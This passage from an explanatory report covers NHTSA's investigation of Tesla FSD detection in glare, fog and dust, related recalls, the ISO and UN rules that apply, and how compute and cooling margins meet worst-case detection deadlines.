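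FSD includes a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

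Tesla began updating the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. There may therefore have been more than nine crashes, and the count alone doesn't give a crash rate.

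NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, Potter reports. The analysis is meant to assess whether FSD can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered questions, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several ask for measurements that published research mostly lacks for cars on sale:

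- How far away can the system detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare?
- How much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting a warning?
- How often does the system miss bad visibility, and how often does it raise a false alarm?

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real cases, so NHTSA also asks what trade-offs Tesla made when it reduced them. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

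NHTSA also quotes Tesla's public claims, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. A driver who believes such a claim may be slower to take over when a warning comes late.

Potter writes that the investigation overlaps directly with the problem of seeing pets at night. The agency's own definition is narrower and covers conditions that the car cannot clear, with a focus on glare, fog and dust. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain.

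The latest document in the public file is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, which gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. The investigation appears to be still open, as there is no sign of a closing document or a recall since the memo.

### Other visibility cases and failed computers

Another investigation, into Tesla's Summon feature, ended without a recall. Summon moves a car at low speed by remote control. Cars using it had struck obstacles such as gates and parked vehicles, but Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports no major crashes. Tesla's software updates improved detection of blocked cameras and aimed to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation.

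Adding radar does not by itself prevent crashes in the dark. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which uses both cameras and radar, after two fatal night-time collisions with stationary vehicles, and in January 2025 it moved the case to an engineering analysis. Radar can detect a stationary car, but driver-assistance software often ignores echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs.

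Far less is public about overheating. The clearest US case is from May 2022, when Tesla recalled about 130,000 cars because the processor that runs the central screen could overheat during fast charging. The processor could then slow down or restart, which might blank the rear-view camera image. A software update improved the cooling. In January 2025, Tesla recalled about 239,000 cars because a short circuit in the car's computer could cut off the rear-view image.

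Neither recall concerned late detections in a self-driving car. Companies do not publish clock speeds, coolant temperatures or missed processing deadlines from their fleets, and US crash-reporting rules do not require them to report a frame processed late if it caused no crash. A computer could therefore throttle on hot afternoons for years without any public record, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence about whether throttling delays detections.

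### What standards and rules require

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Developers have to identify triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, that a sensor or algorithm handles badly. They then assess the risk, improve the design or restrict its use, and test for dangerous conditions they had not foreseen. The standard does not set a minimum visibility or detection range.

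A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and other malfunctions. A failed cooling pump is a malfunction, but a working computer that slows down as designed on a 45 °C day has reached a design limit. A team that treats overheating only as a hardware fault could miss that limit.

In countries that apply the UN rules, UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. With the reaction time and firm braking assumed above, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 43 metres to stop. In 100-metre visibility, the LiDAR in the fog example can only just detect a surface at the required range if it reflects 10% of the light, and it can't detect a darker one at that distance.

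The system must also detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, not switching on or handing control back to the driver. If it asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car, though a severe failure allows an immediate stop. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in those 10 seconds. The system must therefore warn the driver while its sensors and computer still work well enough to keep driving.

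FSD (Supervised) belongs to a different category because the driver remains responsible throughout. UN Regulation 171 covers such assistance systems and requires them to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which relies less on fixed numerical requirements. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe within its declared operating conditions.

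The United States has no federal equivalent of Regulation 157. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards, as it is doing with the Cybercab. California does require companies applying for a permit to declare the conditions in which their driverless cars will operate.

### Designing for the worst case

None of these rules requires a network that adapts to the available computing power. A designer can instead keep a fixed model and give it enough cooling and processing power for the worst case.

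Suppose a detector takes 80 milliseconds on a cool, idle processor and has to finish within 100. On a bad day, heat makes every step take 25% longer, and the detector first waits 40 milliseconds for another program. The result then takes 140 milliseconds. The designer has several remedies:

| Change | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| None | 140 ms |
| Enough cooling to prevent throttling | 112 ms |
| Enough cooling and a processor reserved for the detector | 80 ms |
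| A processor 1.4 times as fast, still hot and shared | 100 ms |

Cooling and a reserved processor work better here than a faster chip, and they leave the network unchanged. Engineers can then measure one network's timing under the hottest and busiest conditions they expect, and an incorrect weather reading can't make the vehicle switch to a weaker detector.

A fixed network is also simpler to test. SWAN's 20 optional layers allow about a million combinations. Even if developers permitted only a few, they would have to test each one in darkness, rain and snow, along with the controller that chooses between them. SkipGate's mistakes on real night and rain scenes show why this testing is needed.

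The margin costs money and uses energy. If power rises in proportion to speed, making a 500-watt computer 1.4 times as fast raises its power draw to 700 watts. In the electric car from the earlier example, the share of range lost at 30 km/h would grow from 10% to 13%. To keep the chip at 90 °C with coolant at 50 °C, the cooling system's thermal resistance would have to fall from 0.08 to 0.057 °C per watt. This is probably more affordable for a robotaxi that earns fares all day than for a cheap private car.

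A computer's spare capacity can also disappear, because a car may keep the same computer for ten years while its maker installs larger networks. The designer also has to know the worst case. A quiet test route, for example, would not reproduce the heavy traffic that delayed Pony.ai's computers the most.

Small vehicles can carry the least spare computing capacity. A delivery robot with a 1-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 500-watt computer for two hours, or a 50-watt board for 20, if it never moved. It also has no space for a car's radiator. Its designers could choose a small fixed detector that always finishes on time, or an adaptive one that does more when the board is cool. At walking pace the robot can stop within a metre or two, so a late detection is far less serious than it would be for a car.
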